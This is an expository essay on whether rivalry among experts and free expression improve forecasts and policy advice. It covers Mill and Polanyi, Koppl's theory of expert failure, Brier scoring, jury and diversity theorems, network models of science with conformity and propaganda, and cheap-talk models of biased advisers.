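# Do competition among experts and freedom of expression improve public forecasts and policy advice?

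## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments and the public rely on experts for forecasts, such as next year's economic growth or the likely size of an epidemic, and for advice about what to do. An expert is someone whose judgement other people rely on because they cannot easily check it themselves, so they may not notice when it is wrong. One old proposal for reducing that risk is to let several groups of experts compete and to let anyone dissent in public without punishment. Supporters expect this to improve forecasts and policy advice. Opponents think that competition rewards showmanship, that open debate gives an audience to falsehoods and to people paid to spread doubt, and that a decision-maker does better with one carefully considered consensus.

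The proposal combines two causes, rivalry among experts and freedom of expression, that can occur separately. A free country may have a single official forecaster whom people can criticise but cannot replace. An autocrat may make three research institutes compete and dismiss the head of any that reports bad news. The two outcomes, accurate forecasts and good advice, can also occur separately, since an economist can predict a recession correctly and then recommend a remedy that makes it worse. The proposal therefore contains four claims, one for each pairing of a cause with an outcome, and support for one is only weak support for the others. Even if economists forecast better when they have more competitors, a free press may not improve health policy.

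### Mill, Holmes and Polanyi on open inquiry

The classic defence of free expression is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which gives four grounds. First, a silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes their own infallibility. Second, a mostly false opinion may still contain a part of the truth that the prevailing view leaves out. Third, a true opinion that nobody contests becomes a prejudice, whose holders cannot say why they believe it. Fourth, they eventually forget what it means. Only the first two grounds are reasons to expect more accurate beliefs. The others concern understanding, which could matter a good deal to advice but might never show up in a forecasting record. For example, an adviser who has forgotten the reasons for a rule will not notice when those reasons stop applying.

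Mill also answered an objection that any government would raise: officials levy taxes and fight wars on their best judgement, without being certain, so they may suppress harmful opinions on the same basis. He replied that people may act on a belief with confidence when others have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and that silencing critics removes the grounds for this confidence. Agreement among experts therefore gives an outsider much weaker evidence for a belief when they would lose their jobs for dissenting than when they could dissent safely. Mill thought losing one's livelihood was about as effective a penalty as prison. The result is now called self-censorship, which means withholding or altering a view to avoid the consequences of stating it.

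Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, but he expected it to benefit calmer bystanders. An experiment that only measures whether debaters change their minds would therefore miss the effect he expected.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes later compared the exchange of ideas to a market in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The United States Supreme Court had upheld twenty-year prison sentences under the Sedition Act of 1918, which, as the National Constitution Center explains, punished a wide range of dissenting speech. Holmes wrote that people best reach the good they want through "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of a thought's truth is its power to win acceptance in the market. This famous passage does not explain why the ideas that win acceptance should be the true ones. Holmes would still have allowed the state to stop speech that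 threatened immediate and serious harm. In *Facts and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer finds little evidence for an older version of the idea, John Milton's suggestion in 1644 that truth does not lose in a free and open encounter.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described a mechanism in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asked how best to use many helpers on a giant jigsaw puzzle. Dividing the pieces among helpers in separate rooms fails, because few of any one person's pieces fit together. Giving each helper a full set is hardly better. The helpers speed up only when they work in sight of one another, so that when one fits a piece, another can see the next move. If one person directs every move, the group becomes about as good as that person. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate in the same way, by adjusting their work to what others have published,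 and that central direction would bring science almost to a halt.

Polanyi's free scientists still cannot publish anything they like. Journals must turn away cranks and frauds, and they often reject a paper because its conclusions look implausible. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred astonishing amounts of energy to it. Physicists could find no fault in the experiment but ignored it, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing. He accepted that the same discipline would sometimes suppress original work. He was therefore arguing for independence among people who had already been screened, which is a much narrower argument than Mill's.

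### Koppl's theory of expert failure

In *Expert Failure*, the economist Roger Koppl (2018) argues that licensing rules and government posts often shield experts from competition, and that the remedy is real rivalry, with free entry for new experts. *Public health and expert failure* (Koppl, 2021) summarizes the reasoning. It defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, and assumes that experts, like everybody else, have mixed motives and limited knowledge. Their errors also tend to favor their incentives, often without their noticing. For example, an econometrician who gets an unwelcome result looks for a mistake, while one who gets the expected result tends to stop looking, so the published work ends up biased even though nobody cheated.

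From there Koppl sorts arrangements by whether experts have rivals and whether they decide or merely advise.

| | Monopoly | Competing experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts decide for others** | "Rule of experts", such as central economic planning: highest risk of failure | "Quasi-rule of experts", such as school vouchers |
| **Experts only advise** | "Expert-dependent choice", such as religion in a theocracy | "Self-rule or autonomy", such as consumer magazines: lowest risk of failure |

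The ranking follows from the assumptions, not from a count of failures. Koppl adds that the risk is higher when the subject is complex or a single buyer dominates the market for advice. American police and prosecutors are often the only significant customers for forensic science, so even laboratories that nominally compete have reason to please them. The number of experts is therefore a poor measure of rivalry. In Koppl's account, rivalry works because each expert knows that the client will also hear from others, and so has a reason to anticipate the rival answer and explain why their own is better.

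The theory attributes expert failure to limited knowledge as well as bad incentives. Garzarelli and Infantino, in the *Symposium on Roger Koppl's Expert Failure* (2019), stress that the division of labour gives specialists only a partial view of a problem, so they can err in good faith even with the right incentives. Koppl's remedy for this is also genuine rivalry among several experts. Supporters accept that some kinds of competition do not work. Murphy (2022), in *Cascading expert failure*, notes that in some models where advisers have interests of their own, rival advisers reveal nothing.

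### Two objections

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox examined the thesis that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech, and concluded that economic theory does not support it. A perfectly competitive market is good at supplying what buyers will pay for. If listeners want reassurance or entertainment, an efficient market will supply that, and it will supply truth only to the extent that they want it and can recognise it.

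Accurate information is hard to recognise, because people who buy information do not know beforehand what they will hear and may still be unable to tell afterwards whether it was true. In one result from economics, sellers end up disclosing everything because buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet, but Goldman and Cox point out that this requires claims that buyers can verify and penalties for lying. A law review article, *The Worst Test of Truth*, adds that fraud and securities law already assumes that markets are bad at identifying truth, which is why the state regulates information more heavily in those areas. These problems do not amount to a case for censorship, since Goldman and Cox also doubt that the state is a reliably disinterested or competent regulator.

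How strongly the objection applies to Koppl depends on whether the client can eventually tell good experts from bad ones. It is strongest when the client is a public that pays for what it enjoys and never learns whether it was true. It applies much less to a finance ministry that records every forecaster's past errors, or to one that makes rival advisers answer each other, as opposing sides do in court.

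Officials tend to raise a more practical objection, that ministers in an emergency may have only hours to decide and cannot referee a dispute between epidemiologists. A paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes the core function of Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) as giving clear, consensus-based advice "at pace". A single channel also makes it clear afterwards who was responsible for which advice, and makes it harder, though evidently not impossible, for politicians to pick the advice that suits them. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reports that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, privately accused ministers in June 2020 of "cherry picking" from SAGE's advice. Defenders of consensus do not always mean unanimity. A statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains consensus as an accurate distillation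 of current knowledge, and recommends publishing the evidence so that outsiders can challenge it.

### How forecasts are scored

Forecasts, at least, can be checked against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25. An event with a probability of 0.8 should still fail to happen one time in five, so a single score is weak evidence of accuracy, and researchers average over many forecasts.

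The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not play. (His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice the modern ones.) Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

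The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared gap is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A forecaster whose true belief is 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16 when stating 0.8, and a worse one of 0.20 when claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Kolassa describes the Brier score as a very common one.

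Accuracy, which the Brier score measures, is easy to confuse with calibration and bias. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Bias is an average error in one direction, such as steady over-optimism about growth. Take ten days, three of them wet, and four imaginary forecasters:

| Forecast | Average error (bias) | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
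| 0.3 every day | 0 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.5 every day | +0.20 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.6 on five days (two wet), 0 on the other five (one wet) | 0 | No | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on the wet days, 0.1 on the dry days | +0.04 | Not quite | 0.01 |

The forecaster who repeats the long-run average has perfect calibration and no bias, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. The last forecaster is slightly too timid but far more accurate. Real forecasters are often overconfident instead. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecast probability was 0.8 or more.

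Forecasts may also improve only because the weather has become easier to predict. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* therefore separates accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. The same problem arises when comparing economists' forecasts before and after a rival enters the field. If the later years were calmer, everyone's errors would shrink, and competition would wrongly appear to be the cause.

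### Why advice is harder to score

Even an excellent forecast may be no use to a decision-maker. The WMO group gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It also says that forecasters may be justified in predicting an event too often when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. This bias would worsen their Brier score but might still keep aircraft safe.

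Policy advice is harder to test than forecasts because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy that the government rejected. If ministers close schools and an epidemic fades, it might have faded anyway. If they heed a warning and no disaster follows, the warning looks foolish, even though it may have prevented the disaster. Advice also offers fewer cases to check, since a government chooses once about a given war or epidemic, while a forecaster makes hundreds of predictions that can each be compared with what happened.

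Advice also includes value judgements. Two advisers may agree on how many lives a restriction would save and how much schooling children would miss, and still recommend opposite things. Later events cannot show which of them was right. Koppl concedes that failures in British pandemic advice are often contested or hard to document. The one he considers unambiguous, the failure to weigh the economic costs of lockdown, was an omission rather than a wrong prediction.

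Koppl's school defines expert failure, in Murphy's wording, as advice that leads to a worse situation than the buyer of the advice expected. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what would have happened otherwise. But sound advice followed by bad luck counts as a failure, and an adviser can avoid failing by promising very little.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. They build mathematical models in which the right decision is defined in advance, or set laboratory tasks with a correct answer. Outside the laboratory, they check whether advisers sought contrary evidence, stated their uncertainty and told the decision-maker about disagreements. Such checks on procedure are often the best evidence available, but they can be circular. For example, an inquiry that criticises a committee for hearing no dissenters assumes that dissent would have improved the advice.

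## Models of many honest experts: when numbers, variety and contact help

The simplest mathematical models of expert advice assume that every expert reports what they honestly believe. Researchers use them to study whether a decision-maker gains from hearing more experts, hearing more varied ones, or letting the experts talk to each other.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of an odd number of voters picks the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter is the most reliable.

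If each voter is right with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *k* of *n* voters are right is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance of a correct majority. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With the same *p*, the majority is right about 75% of the time with eleven voters and about 98% with 101. If *p* is 0.4, it is right about 25% of the time with eleven voters and 2% with 101. Even competent people can be right less than half the time on a question where the obvious evidence is misleading, and a large majority then makes the wrong answer look certain.

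Independence is the harder condition to meet. If all eleven voters take their answer from the same report, which is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Fear can lower accuracy further. Suppose the official view is wrong, each expert has a 60% chance of seeing this, and a third of those who see it endorse the official view anyway to protect their jobs. Each expert then has only a 40% chance of publicly giving the right answer, and a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time instead of 75%.

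### Averaging forecasts

Many forecasts are quantities, which a decision-maker can average. The diversity prediction theorem states that

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three experts forecast 90, 100 and 125, and the true value is 100. Their mean forecast is 105, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 625, which average 241.67. The forecasts differ from their mean by −15, −5 and 20, so their variance is 216.67. Subtracting this variance from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean, 241.67 − 216.67 = 25.

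To prove this, we write each expert's error as the gap between their forecast and the mean forecast plus the gap between the mean forecast and the truth. When we square this sum and average over the experts, the cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is Pythagoras's theorem applied to forecasts.

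Since a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals. That is a good reason to average when nobody knows which expert to trust. But the mean can still be less accurate than the best expert, as it was here, where the expert who said 100 was exactly right.

People sometimes read the minus sign as proof that more variety means less error. The mistake is to treat the two terms on the right as if one could change while the other stayed put. Both depend on the same forecasts, so an expert who moves away from the group usually changes both. Here are two ways of adding variety to the example:

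| Forecasts (truth = 100) | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 125 | 241.67 | 216.67 | 25 |
| 75, 100, 125 | 416.67 | 416.67 | 0 |
| 90, 100, 155 | 1,041.67 | 816.67 | 225 |

In the second row, the lowest forecaster's error grows and now cancels the highest forecaster's, so the group's forecast becomes perfect. In the third row, the variety almost quadruples and the squared error rises ninefold. Romaniega gives a similar case, in which diversity rises more than threefold and the squared error more than fortyfold, and criticises the social scientist Scott Page for telling students that a crowd goes badly wrong only when its members think alike. This can also happen when members disagree widely but mostly err on the same side. Page makes the point correctly in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that picking the three most diverse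 forecasters makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

### The limit that correlated errors set

The theorem describes forecasts after the outcome is known. To see in advance what another expert is worth, suppose that each of *n* experts makes errors that average zero with variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. Forecasters who share data, methods or assumptions will have a positive ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*², so

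variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

As *n* grows, the variance of the mean approaches its lower limit, ρσ². The table shows this variance as a share of one expert's variance.

| Correlation between experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 60% | 60% |

If the errors of a hundred experts have a correlation of 0.3, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of three independent experts. The average of ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is more accurate than that of any number of experts with a correlation of 0.3. If the experts also share a bias, averaging doesn't reduce it.

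This is a strong argument for letting outsiders in but a weak one for simply adding more experts. If ten equally accurate experts have errors with a correlation of 0.3, adding one equally accurate newcomer whose errors are independent of theirs reduces the variance of the plain average from 37% to 31.4% of one expert's variance. Adding ninety more experts of the original type instead would reduce it to 30.7%, which is only slightly lower. Even a newcomer with seven times the error variance of each original expert would improve the average slightly. These figures assume that the newcomer's errors average zero, which is a lot to assume about someone paid by an interested party.

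### Hong and Page on diverse problem-solvers

Advisers often have to search for a good policy instead of estimating a number. Hong and Page (2004) modelled such a search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their model has a circle of 2,000 points, each representing a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has a list of three different step sizes, such as (1, 4, 11). This solver checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same with four steps and eleven steps, and keeps cycling through the three until none leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops when no member can find a higher value.

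With steps of up to 12, the ten solvers that scored best alone averaged 92.56 as a group, while ten picked at random averaged 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the gap was wider, with averages of 93.52 and 96.08. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". However, the solvers hardly differed in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so picking a group at random meant losing very little skill.

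They supported the simulation with a theorem. Suppose no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, every solution except the best can be improved by some solver, and there is a single best solver. Then, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* larger, such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the *N*₁ best of *N* solvers drawn at random.

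In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions may have equal value. One solver can then move the group from the first to the second while another moves it back, and the group never reaches the best solution. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the proof still needs unlimited identical copies of each solver. Thompson illustrates the problem with six solvers, picked by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, so the random group contains everybody and always succeeds. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are one solver fifty times over, and by assumption fifty copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with its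 best member, having assumed that the pool always succeeds and the best member sometimes fails, so it is no help to an employer choosing twenty people from a thousand applicants.

Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness. Groups that she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, disagree with her because some diverse groups do regularly beat random ones. They also note that Page and another defender, Kuehn, have answered the objection about ties. In their own replication, nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs without the strict conditions that the theorem needs, so the simulation holds up much better than the theorem.

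Grim and colleagues found a different weakness in the simulation. Its "best" solvers were just lucky, because the values on the circle are random. One point's value is no guide to the next, and step sizes that work well on one circle are useless on another. A real expert on fuel economy who can judge this year's cars should also be able to judge next year's. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, some solvers did well on one problem after another, and groups of these experts usually beat the diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the group worked together and how many search methods were available.

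The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws the modest conclusion that, unlike in a relay race, the best individuals are not by definition the best team. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies. For policy advice, the most demanding assumption may be one that the dispute over clones has overshadowed, namely that every solver ranks the solutions identically and so accepts any improvement another finds. Advisers who weigh lives against schooling differently will disagree about what counts as an improvement. Romaniega built a version in which one member can undo another's change, and the group then deadlocks. Under those assumptions, an able but fairly uniform group beats a diverse one that includes a single member who makes a single kind of mistake. Romaniega presents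 this only to show how much the result depends on the choice of assumptions, not as a fact about society.

Research on real groups suggests that the type of task also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more when they solve hard technical problems. This fits the arithmetic of averaging, since errors in estimates can cancel out, but mistakes in a proof or an engineering design rarely do.

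### Why less contact can help scientists

So far, contact between experts has appeared only as a source of correlated mistakes. But experts also learn from each other, and Polanyi's jigsaw helpers sped up because they could watch one another. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman took a model by the economists Bala and Goyal and used it to ask how much contact scientists should have. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe a simple version, which works as follows:

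1. Scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B actually works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists think it could equally be slightly worse than A, at 45%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better.
3. In each round, every scientist gives the treatment they favour to a number of patients. Those who favour A learn nothing new about B.
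4. Scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. The process ends when everyone favours A, so that nobody tests B any more, or when everyone is almost certain that B is better.

With these numbers, each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Four successes and six failures in ten patients multiply the odds by (45/55)², or about 0.67. Even though B is better, about 26% of ten-patient trials will show more failures than successes.

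In a ring of six scientists, every second one favours B, with degrees of belief of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. In one unlucky round, each of these three gets four successes in ten. Each sees only their own bad result, because both neighbours are using A. Their beliefs fall to 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67, so all three keep testing B, and better results will probably follow. If all six had shared their results, each would have seen all three bad ones, and the three beliefs would have fallen to 0.36, 0.41 and 0.47. Everyone would then favour A, nobody would test B again, and the community would be permanently wrong, even though every scientist was honest and reasoned correctly.

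Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. Limited contact delays agreement, which lets a true minority view survive a run of unlucky results. It also slows agreement on the truth, because favourable results about B spread slowly around a ring. In the simulations reported in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), communities in which everyone shared with everyone reached the truth less often than communities with three sparser arrangements, but the differences were fairly minor.

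Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor explored the model more fully in 2017. According to Weatherall and colleagues, they found that less contact helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little difference between the treatments, or few trials per round. In the example above, a hundred patients per trial would cut the share of misleading results from 26% to about 13%, and a thousand would cut it to less than 0.1%. A large field with big studies therefore has little to gain from keeping its researchers apart. Separation is more likely to help when a few teams have small samples, as they might early in an epidemic.

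Other models of group problem-solving give similar results. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reviews work in which groups with fewer links between members performed better, especially on complex tasks. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which groups did best when they mixed people of different abilities. Clustering people with similar knowledge also helped in the long run, because it preserved variety across the whole population. Rival schools of thought with their own journals and institutes somewhat resemble these clusters.

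### When scientists want to fit in

The scientists in Zollman's model care only about which treatment works. Weatherall and O'Connor added a desire to conform. In their model, each scientist adds a bonus of *k*(*a* − *b*) to a treatment's expected success rate, where *a* is the number of neighbours who used that treatment in the last round, *b* is the number who used the other one, and *k* is the strength of the desire to conform. Suppose a scientist believes that B works 55% of the time and A 50%, but all nine neighbours used A in the last round. With *k* = 0.0005, A is worth 0.5045 and B 0.5455, so the scientist uses B. With *k* = 0.1, A is worth 1.4 and B −0.35, so the scientist uses A and produces no new evidence about B.

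In communities of ten, everyone settled on the better treatment in 96% of runs when *k* was 0.0005 but in only 55% when it was 0.1, little better than chance. Conformity did more harm when there were more options. When *k* was 0.5, scientists choosing among five treatments found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as by guessing, whereas scientists with no wish to conform found it more than 88% of the time. Conformity did less harm when the better treatment was better by a wide margin.

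Outsiders would not notice anything wrong in these communities. When *k* was 1, all the scientists acted alike in 99% of runs but agreed on which treatment was better in only about 16%. In most runs, some scientists went along with the group while privately believing that the other treatment was better. Weatherall and O'Connor compare these scientists with Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew that variolation, a deliberate mild infection with smallpox, protected patients but hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues.

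The model has no censor, and the scientists publish every result. But *k* could equally represent the risk of losing a grant or a post, and the model then gives a reason to value freedom of expression even among people who never lie. Punishing dissent changes which experiments people run, so the evidence that would have proved the dissenters right may never be collected.

Conformity can also help. In another of Zollman's models, each person starts with private information that is usually right and then adopts the majority view among their neighbours. This often improves accuracy because it pools independent information, as in Condorcet's theorem. The benefit depends on people starting out mostly right, which is not the case when most experts still doubt a new discovery.

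Mistrust has mixed effects too. A contributor to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* explains that a lack of trust can slow the spread of misleading results, much as a sparse network does, and that having people from other demographic groups present can weaken the pressure to conform. But *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes a model in which scientists who discounted evidence from people with different beliefs split into lasting factions, even though everyone could see everyone else's results. Their beliefs about unrelated questions became correlated, and generally less accurate. So disagreement protects a minority view only when people still take each other's evidence seriously.

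### Misleading policymakers with true results

Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers and a propagandist to Zollman's model to represent the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. The policymakers start out sceptical of B, run no trials, and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that favour A. The scientists are honest, and the propagandist does not invent or alter any results. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly came to agree that B was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

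A rough calculation shows why. Suppose ten scientists test B on ten patients each, and B works 55% of the time. Each scientist averages one more success than failure per round. On average, 2.6 of the ten scientists get more failures than successes, and their results together contain about eight more failures than successes. The propagandist passes these results on. A policymaker who listens to five scientists therefore receives +5 from them and −8 from the propagandist, and moves further from the truth each round. One who listens to all ten receives +10 and −8, and slowly learns the truth.

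The propagandist misleads policymakers partly because they hear some bad results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If they recognised the repeats, listening to five scientists would be just enough. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations without double counting and found the same pattern, though the propagandist had less influence.

More scientists do not necessarily help. With fifty scientists, a policymaker who still listens to five gets +5 from them, while the propagandist has five times as many misleading results to choose from. Larger studies help a great deal. If each of ten scientists tested a hundred patients, one scientist's result would on average outweigh everything the propagandist could find. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists combine small studies before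 they publish.

They also considered a propagandist who funds new trials and hides the unwelcome results. With a fixed budget, the propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. One study of a thousand patients would almost certainly show that B is better, whereas a thousand one-patient studies would yield about 450 failures for the propagandist to publicise. Here a larger scientific community does protect policymakers, because the propagandist no longer relies on its results. But when the community is large and the problem hard, selecting from other people's work is cheaper and more effective than funding trials.

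An honest journalist can have a similar but milder effect. In another simulation, policymakers relied entirely on a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, repeating an old result when there was no new one for A. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the average result in favour of B was stronger than the average result against it. But they moved more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and this "fair" reporting never did better than reporting two results picked at random. Giving both sides equal time therefore informs policymakers less well than showing how much evidence each side has.

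The propagandist also complicates Zollman's case for limited contact. When studies are large and the difference between treatments is clear, honest evidence outweighs the propaganda, and a long debate gives policymakers time to learn. But when studies are small and the difference is slight, each extra round of debate gives the propagandist more misleading results to pass on. A loosely connected community is best at finding the truth but slow to settle on it, so in this case it may leave the public misled for longer.

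## Models of advisers who want to sway the decision

Many advisers care what the government decides. A flood agency may want more flood defences than the government would choose if it knew all the facts, and a finance department may want fewer. Economists' models of such advisers usually assume that the adviser knows the truth and the decision-maker does not, but that the decision-maker knows which way the adviser leans. The models differ in how many advisers there are, whether advisers can lie, and whether finding or revealing evidence takes money or effort.

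### One biased adviser

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a single adviser who can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. They showed that such an adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose the right amount to spend on flood defences is between £0 and £100 million, with every amount equally likely. The agency advising the government knows the right amount but always wants to spend £10 million more. If the government believed exact figures, the agency would add £10 million to each. If the government then subtracted £10 million, the agency would add £20 million, and so on, so the government can't rely on exact figures.

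The agency can still credibly say whether the need is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The government then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the right amount is exactly 30, the agency wants 40, which is 25 away from both, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 15 when the right amount is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, so it reports the correct range out of self-interest.

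The same reasoning shows how precise the agency can be. The amount it wants at each boundary must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring ranges, so each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 10, each range would be 40 wider than the last, so three ranges do not fit between 0 and 100. With a bias of 2, five ranges fit, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64.

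| Agency's bias (£ million) | Ranges it can distinguish | Government's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 1 (no information) | 28.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 0 | Exact figure | 0 |

These are the best cases. The government might also ignore the agency, which would then have no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, in the best case, the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later fixed an error in one of Crawford and Sobel's proofs, but the theorem was correct.

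### Adding a second adviser

Suppose the finance department also knows the right amount but wants to spend £10 million less. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) modelled a decision-maker who consults two such experts one after the other. Consulting both always helped when the experts were biased in opposite directions, but never when they were biased in the same direction. A second agency that also wanted more flood defences would have little reason to expose the first agency's exaggeration.

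Krishna and Morgan proved that one report from each expert never reveals the whole truth, even when the experts have opposing interests. Suppose the government spends whatever an agency recommends unless the finance department objects, in which case it spends 20 less. The right amount is 50, but the agency wants 60 and the department wants 40. If the agency truthfully says 50, the department gains nothing by objecting, because 30 is as far from 40 as 50 is. If the agency says 60, the department objects and the government spends 40, which is worse for the agency than 50. But if the agency says 80, the department objects and the government spends 60, as the agency wanted. Letting opposed experts rebut each other can bring out the whole truth, which is a reason to prefer a hearing to a pair of separate memos.

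Two advisers with the same bias can help in theory if they report at the same time. The government takes the lower of their two figures, so neither can raise spending by exaggerating alone. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that this arrangement is fragile. If both advisers say 60 instead of 50, the government spends 60, and neither has reason to name a lower figure. The arrangement also fails if advisers occasionally misread the facts, because the lower figure may then be a mistake. The government would have to give some weight to both figures, and each adviser would gain by inflating its own.

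The advice to choose experts with opposite biases also depends on whether the government can commit in advance. In the model in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a decision-maker who can do so benefits from a second expert even if that expert is as biased as the first, and prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

### Questions with several dimensions

Battaglini showed that biased advisers can be much more useful when a policy involves more than one choice, as most do. Suppose a government should spend £60 million on hospitals and £40 million on schools but does not know this. Two advisers know the right amounts, but one wants to spend £10 million more on each, and the other wants to move £10 million from schools to hospitals.

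The first adviser is biased only about the total, and the second only about the gap between the two budgets. So the government asks the first only for the gap and the second only for the total. If the second truthfully says that the total should be 100, the first can only choose how to divide 100. The first adviser's ideal is 70 for hospitals and 50 for schools, and the closest available division is 60 and 40, so the first does best by reporting the true gap of 20. With the gap fixed at 20, the second adviser, whose ideal is 70 for hospitals and 30 for schools, also does best by telling the truth, and the government learns both numbers exactly.

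Battaglini's method depends on the direction of the advisers' biases, not their size. If the first adviser wanted 1,000 more for each budget, 60 and 40 would still be the division of 100 closest to their ideal. The method works for almost any pair of directions, but it fails when the two advisers push in the same direction or in exactly opposite ones. Two lobbies that disagree only about the total therefore cannot help with the total in this way. The method still works if the advisers make occasional errors. It also works if they secretly agree on what to say, at least when, as here, an adviser's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal.

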